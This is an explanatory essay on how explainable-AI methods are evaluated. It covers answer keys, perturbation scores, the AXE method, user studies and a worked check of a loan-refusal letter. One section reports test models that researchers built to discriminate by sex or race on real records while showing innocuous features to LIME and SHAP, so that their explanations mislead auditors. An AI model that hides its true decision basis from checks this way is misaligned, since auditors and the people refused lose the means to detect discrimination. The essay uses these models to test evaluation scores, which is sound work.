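A tribunal could not discover whether income or years in the job was the real main reason for refusing the applicant with 40 points. It could order the lender to compare her with people who just passed, which would put income first. That would settle what the lender has to write, and other applicants would benefit from the consistency, but the tribunal would have to choose the comparison itself because the model does not contain one. It also could not establish whether she would have repaid the loan, since she never received it.

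Claims of discrimination can involve both kinds of question. Suppose a lender's model rejects a woman who took several years off work to raise children. The model doesn't use sex but does count years in employment. If the tribunal changes only her recorded sex, the model still rejects her. If it also adds the years that a man with her career would probably have worked, the model approves her. Both results are facts about the model, and the tribunal has to decide which comparison discrimination law requires.

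## How to judge explanation methods without an answer key

A tribunal can check one disputed explanation by rerunning the model, but a lender or hospital choosing a method for thousands of decisions needs to know beforehand how good the method's explanations tend to be. Real decisions don't come with correct explanations to compare against, so researchers have invented substitutes.

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 362 publications that each proposed a way to score explanations automatically. They found more than 400 scores and sorted them into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups are meant to measure faithfulness directly. Few scores come with a threshold for what counts as good, and researchers don't agree on which scores to use or how to combine them. The reviewers did not run the scores to compare them, so the review shows how varied the practice is but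 not which scores work.

Most of the tests belong to a few families, each of which relies on an assumption. The table also includes tests with people, which the review left out.

| What researchers do | What earns a good score | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the explanation with an answer key | It marks the features in the key | The model uses those features |
| Alter the features it ranks highest | The output changes a lot | The model treats altered cases as it treats real ones |
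| Explain two similar cases | The explanations are similar | The model itself treats the cases alike |
| Count the features it lists | The list is short | Leaving out the rest misleads nobody |
| Predict the model's output from the top features | The predictions are right | Features that predict the output are the important ones |
| Give the explanation to people | They do better at a task | The task resembles what they need the explanation for |

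Any of these assumptions can fail. For example, a model may treat two nearly identical applicants very differently. A faithful method should then explain the two decisions differently, but it will score lower for doing so.

### Answer keys drawn by people

In medical imaging, the answer key is often an outline that a radiologist has drawn around a tumour, and the score is the overlap between the outline and the area the explanation marks. Suppose a network has learned to detect cancer from a label that one hospital puts on its cancer patients' scans. An explanation that marks the label correctly shows what the network relies on but scores zero, while one that marks the tumour gets a perfect score and hides the fault. This is one of Biecek and Samek's objections to such keys.

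A match between the map and the outline is ambiguous too. As Dembinsky and colleagues point out, a convincing map may be a faithful account of a sound network or an unfaithful account of a faulty one. Nobody can tell which from the outline. In photographs, the main object is also usually near the middle, so a method that always marked the middle would score well while ignoring the model.

The outline does help us check whether the network uses the same parts of the image as a radiologist would, but only if other evidence has already established that the explanation is faithful to the network.

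### Altering the inputs

Perturbation tests don't require an answer key. Researchers alter the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. A common version, PGI ("prediction gap on important features"), adds random noise to the top features and averages the size of the change. Its counterpart, PGU, does the same to the lowest-ranked features, where a small change is a good sign.

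Tests that alter one feature at a time can miss features that duplicate each other's effect. If an applicant's low income and high debt were each enough for a refusal, altering either one alone doesn't change the decision, so both look unimportant. Some researchers instead delete a feature and retrain the model, but this tests a different model from the one being explained.

Altered cases may also be unrealistic. Adding noise to a patient's record can produce a 21-year-old with twelve pregnancies, and a network's output for that record may have no bearing on real patients. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used computer-generated birds partly because removing a part from a natural image means filling the gap with something invented.

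Rawal and colleagues raise a deeper objection in their 2025 paper, which is that many of these tests are circular. The tests reward an explanation for imitating the model on a cloud of altered copies of the case. If m(x) is the model's output for the real case x, and I is the explanation's list of importances, the explanation implies that the output for an altered copy z will be

m(x) + I · (z − x)

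The score measures the gap between the output predicted from the list I and the model's true output m(z), averaged over the altered copies of the patient's data. A computer can search for the I with the smallest gap, and therefore the best possible score, and this search is itself an explanation method. With bell-curve noise and squared gaps, the search amounts to LIME, and as the noise shrinks towards zero, it turns into the plain gradient. If the copies instead replace the patient's values with averages, with suitable weights, it turns into SHAP.

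The choice of altered copies can change which explanation method scores best. Suppose a model squares its only feature, and the feature is 3, so the output is 9. If the altered copies are at 2.9 and 3.1, the best value of the feature's importance score, I, is 6, which is the gradient. If the only copy is at 0, the best value is 3, because the output rises by 9 over a distance of 3. A researcher would therefore rank gradients above a method that gives 3 on the first test, but below it on the second.

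PGI does not fit the formula exactly, because it measures how far the output moves without comparing that movement with a prediction. But one could still search for the features that move the output most when changed and call them the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues see the same danger with counterfactuals, since software that searches for the closest case with a different outcome will do well on a score for closeness.

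A circular score can still be useful, since any precise score has some explanation that maximises it. But circularity means that a high score shows only that a method does well on what the score measures, and someone still has to argue that this is worth knowing.

### Predicting the model from real cases

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) starts from the idea that a description of how features drive a model contains a falsifiable claim, because people should be able to use the description to predict what the model does. AXE, the scoring method that Rawal and colleagues proposed, applies this idea to feature attributions. It has five steps:

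1. Take the n features with the largest importances, ignoring their signs.
2. Remove all other features from the dataset.
3. Find the k real cases that most resemble the explained case on the features that remain.
4. Guess the model's output for the explained case from its outputs for these neighbours.
5. Compare the guess with the actual output, repeat for every case, and report the share of correct guesses.

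The guesses are about the model's outputs and not about who really has diabetes, so a bad model can have a good explanation.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate the method with four clouds of points centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that outputs 1 when the first feature is positive and 0 otherwise. They explain the output for (2, 2). If the explanation is the first feature, the neighbours are points with a first value near 2, which all have an output of 1, so the guess is right. If the explanation is the second feature, the neighbours come from both upper clouds and about half have an output of 1, so the guess is no better than chance. PGI is worse at distinguishing these two explanations. A little noise leaves the first feature positive, so the output doesn't change and both explanations score zero. Noise large enough to give them different scores also moves many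 of the altered points outside all four clouds.

AXE follows from three principles. Under "local contextualization", a score should not favour giving everyone the same explanation, because a model may treat different people differently. Under "model relativism", it should not favour the same explanation for every model. Under "on-manifold evaluation", it should not depend on how the model handles unrealistic cases. Scoring explanations against a tumour outline violates model relativism, because the outline stays the same whichever network a hospital uses. Perturbation tests violate on-manifold evaluation.

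Rawal and colleagues calculated AXE scores for the woman in the Pima data whose prediction four methods explained differently, using four features and five neighbours. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and gradients 0.4. They conclude that SHAP is the most useful of the four for predicting the network's behaviour. This is thin evidence because it concerns one patient. All four scores are also multiples of 0.2, so each is presumably the share of her five neighbours whom the network also classed as diabetic, which would mean that SHAP beat Integrated Gradients by one neighbour.

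The scores also don't resolve the disagreement over whether her BMI counted for or against diabetes. AXE ignores signs, so reversing the sign of BMI in the SHAP chart would leave the chart's score at 1.0.

### A test with deceptive models

Rawal and colleagues have stronger evidence from models built to deceive. On real records, a credit model decided by sex and criminal-justice models decided by race, but on the artificial records that LIME or SHAP generate, they used one or two innocuous features instead. The researchers wrote correct explanations, which named the protected feature, and incorrect ones, which named an innocuous feature, then checked which kind each score rated higher. Across ten set-ups on three datasets, AXE rated the correct explanations higher every time, PGI in seven set-ups and PGU in three.

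In the credit model that misled LIME, for example, AXE scored explanations that named sex at 1.00 and those that named the innocuous feature at 0.68. PGI scored them at 0.03 and 0.15, rating the false explanations higher, because it also runs the model on artificial records, where the model's dependence on sex does not show. In a separate comparison of explanation methods, PGI and PGU ranked explanations made of random numbers particularly high.

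An AXE score needs a reference point. In the deceptive-model tests, explanations that included neither the protected feature nor a decoy scored about 0.53 on the COMPAS data and 0.79 on a dataset about crime in American communities. An uninformative explanation can therefore score 0.79. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend comparing any score with that of a random explanation, which would reveal such cases.

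### Whether AXE has an answer key after all

Rawal and colleagues describe AXE as agnostic about ground truth, which is fair in the sense that it needs no ideal explanation to compare others with. But it does check its guesses against the model's outputs. It counts a feature as important if the feature helps to predict those outputs among real cases, which is only one possible definition of importance.

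The difference matters when features are correlated. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and in its records people with higher incomes always pay higher rents. An applicant's neighbours by rent are the same people as her neighbours by income, so an explanation that lists rent gets the same AXE score as one that lists income. Yet changing the rent in her record would not affect the decision. The deceptive models were not a test of this case, because their decisions depended on one protected feature and the rival features predicted their outputs much less well.

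AXE treats suppressor variables as Haufe and colleagues do. In their example, knowing the disturbance X₂ alone does not help anyone guess the model's output, so an explanation that ranks X₂ first does no better than chance when n is 1. Like their requirement, AXE has difficulty with features that matter only in combination. For example, it detects the importance of the two coin tosses only when n is 2.

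AXE therefore replaces the missing answer key with a check of how well certain features predict the model's output for real people. This is useful to an auditor who wants a rough picture of how a model behaves, but it is the wrong check for an applicant who wonders what would happen if she earned more, because the answer depends on the model's output for an altered record that may resemble nobody in the data.

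### Telling similar models apart

In a January 2026 follow-up, Rawal and colleagues apply the three principles to Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that are about equally accurate. If two of these models reach their decisions in different ways, the explanations should show the difference, so that a bank or hospital can choose between them. The explanations should match if the models work differently only on unrealistic cases.

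Fixed answer keys can hide real differences between models. Suppose one linear model has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and another has weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The usual agreement measures compare only the signs and order of the weights, so an explanation with two positive numbers, the first one larger, gets a perfect score for both models. But the first feature's weight is 2.3 times the second's in one model and 1.7 times in the other. The problem lies partly in the measures, since a score that compared sizes would distinguish the two models.

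AXE has its own limitation because it uses only a model's outputs for the real cases. If two models agree on every applicant in the data, any explanation gets the same score for both, even if one model relies on income and the other on rent. The follow-up in effect allows for this when it claims that AXE can distinguish models that make different predictions. The follow-up also reports the same deceptive-model experiment as the 2025 paper, so it clarifies the argument without adding evidence.

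### Whether correct explanations help people

AXE uses a program, rather than a person, to predict a model's output from an explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested people. Earlier experiments had mostly used pictures, in which participants could recognise the bird or the building without help, so Baer and colleagues wanted a task that people could not do without the explanation.

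Researchers showed 200 people wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each line was 200 points long and contained a 30-point peak (class A) or valley (class B) at a random position, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. Colours along the line showed which stretch the AI had supposedly used. One group saw the coloured stretch in exactly the right place. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the peak or valley. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

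| Overlap | Average share of correct predictions | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Correctness clearly mattered, but its effect was uneven. The difference in results between 100% and 85% correctness could be due to chance. The experiment ruled out a drop of ten percentage points or more between 70% and 55%, and both of those groups did little better than guessing. Improving a method from 55% to 70% would raise its benchmark score but would not have helped anyone in this task.

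Fully correct explanations were not enough either. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 lines right, while many of the others scored close to chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule they were apparently following. Asking people whether they understood was a poor substitute for testing them. 40% of participants at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% overlap agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

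The experiment did not use an actual AI. The supposed AI always followed the true rule, so an explanation that was right about the AI was also right about the task, which often isn't true in practice. Everyone saw some explanation, so nobody knows whether the people with the badly shifted colours would have done better or worse without one. Real methods also make mistakes other than marking a neighbouring stretch. The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to loans or scans, but the experiment is good evidence that a faithfulness score cannot replace a test with people.

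### What user studies can miss

Tests with people cannot replace a check on faithfulness either. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, criticise treating user studies as the gold standard. They report that explanations sometimes help people, sometimes make no difference and sometimes make them worse at their task. They attribute much of this variation to context, which researchers often ignore. Studies that use real experts, real data and real tasks can give very different results from simplified ones.

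Sokol and Vogt's more serious point is that an explanation can be effective but wrong. People may find it clear, trust the model more and act on the explanation, even though it misdescribes the model. Sokol and Vogt consider this dangerous, whereas a correct explanation that nobody can use merely wastes effort. They mention a well-known 1978 experiment in which people asked to jump the queue at a photocopier and gave reasons that contained no real information. Such reasons can still persuade, and they would score well in a user study that measured only satisfaction or trust.

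One proposal is to test the parts of an explanation system separately, as software engineers test components before they test a whole program. Researchers can check how LIME generates its altered copies of an input without recruiting participants. Testing whether people read the resulting chart correctly requires a user study, which should use content already known to be right. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether a failure came from the calculation or the chart. One study found that people shown a drawing of a decision tree thought the feature at the top was the most important. A faithfulness score would not reveal that mistake, because the drawing was accurate.

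Sokol and Vogt go too far when they suggest that, because researchers have already tested counterfactual explanations thoroughly with people, a new algorithm for generating them needs only technical tests. They themselves warn that such results may not carry over from one use to another. For example, studies of short counterfactuals could not have shown that benefit recipients in Rotterdam would understand counterfactuals that changed 70 features.

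The choice of participants also matters. Biecek and Samek note that testing an explanation meant for expert radiologists on inexperienced medical students may give misleading results. They would judge a method by whether it measurably benefits its intended users, and that benefit may be quite different for a patient, a radiologist and a developer.

### Different uses, different criteria

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 people with experience of financial investment about which qualities of an explanation matter for which uses. Participants rated the importance of 12 criteria, from 1 to 5, for up to six uses. The table shows the combined averages for five criteria and three uses.

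| Criterion | Auditing a model | Making a decision with a model's help | Learning about a subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 4.66 | 4.22 | 4.24 |
| Covers everything the model uses | 4.28 | 3.34 | 4.03 |
| Stays the same for similar cases | 3.97 | 3.88 | 4.27 |
| Easy to understand | 3.60 | 4.07 | 4.19 |
| Shows how certain the model is | 4.06 | 4.31 | 3.94 |

Participants thought that auditors need completeness more than ease, and that the reverse is true for people who have a decision to make. Faithfulness scored above 4 for every use. Participants also rated "translucence" highly, meaning that an explanation makes its limits clear, which Liao and colleagues say current methods rarely do.

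These are a few people's opinions about imagined situations, and nobody checked whether the criteria they preferred would have helped them. None of the six uses involved people contesting decisions about themselves, so the ratings provide little information about refused applicants.

Liao and colleagues suggest multiplying a method's score on each criterion by the criterion's importance for the intended use and adding up the results. This would make methods easier to compare, but a false explanation could still score well by being very clear. It seems safer to reject false explanations first and score only the rest on the other criteria.

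### Checking the explanation of one refusal

The lender scores each applicant by adding three times her income, in units of £10,000, to twice her years in the job, and approves anyone with at least 31 points. It refused the applicant who earned £40,000 and had been in her job for two years, because she scored 16. Suppose the lender has drafted a letter that gives low income as the main reason, and wants to know whether the letter explains the refusal well.

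Nobody can test the claim until the lender has written down what it means. The letter is for the applicant, who wants to decide whether and when to apply again, so a suitable question would be which feature put her furthest behind the applicants who narrowly passed, whose averages are £80,000 and four years. The lender needs to write down the question and the letter's purpose before choosing a score because, as Sarpong and Commey note, finding faults in a model, earning users' trust and complying with regulations call for different criteria.

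The lender can then check the draft for false statements. Compared with this group, her income lowered her score by 12 points and her time in the job lowered it by 4, so the main claim is true. If the draft also gave her debts as a reason, the lender could change the debts in her record, see that the score stays at 16, and delete the sentence. It should also test what a reader is likely to infer. With an income of £80,000, she would have scored 3 × 8 + 2 × 2 = 28 and the lender would have refused her again, but many people would conclude from the letter that £80,000 would have been enough.

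To find out whether people really draw that conclusion, the lender can show the draft to people who might apply for such a loan and ask what it would decide in cases like these:

| Income | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| £80,000 | 2 | 28 | Refusal |
| £90,000 | 2 | 31 | Approval |
| £50,000 | 4 | 23 | Refusal |
| £50,000 | 8 | 31 | Approval |

A second group should see the refusal without any reason, which is the comparison missing from the experiment by Baer and colleagues. If readers of the draft do no better than this group, or mostly expect an approval at £80,000, the letter has failed even though every sentence in it is true. A better version might add that she would have passed with £90,000 in her present job, or with £50,000 after eight years there. The lender can test the standard letter once, and again when the model or the wording changes, instead of running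 a new study for every applicant.

Finally, the lender should disclose the other explanations it could have given. A comparison with all applicants would have ranked her time in the job first. The lender could also retrain the model 100 times and repeat the original comparison. If 35 of the new versions ranked time in the job first, the letter would still be true of the model that refused her, but it should mention this result. If the lender estimated the numbers by random sampling, it should repeat the estimate and report how much the numbers vary.

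A letter that passed all these checks could still be useless to an auditor investigating sex discrimination. Her question is different, and to answer it she would have to test the model on pairs of applications that differ in the applicant's sex.
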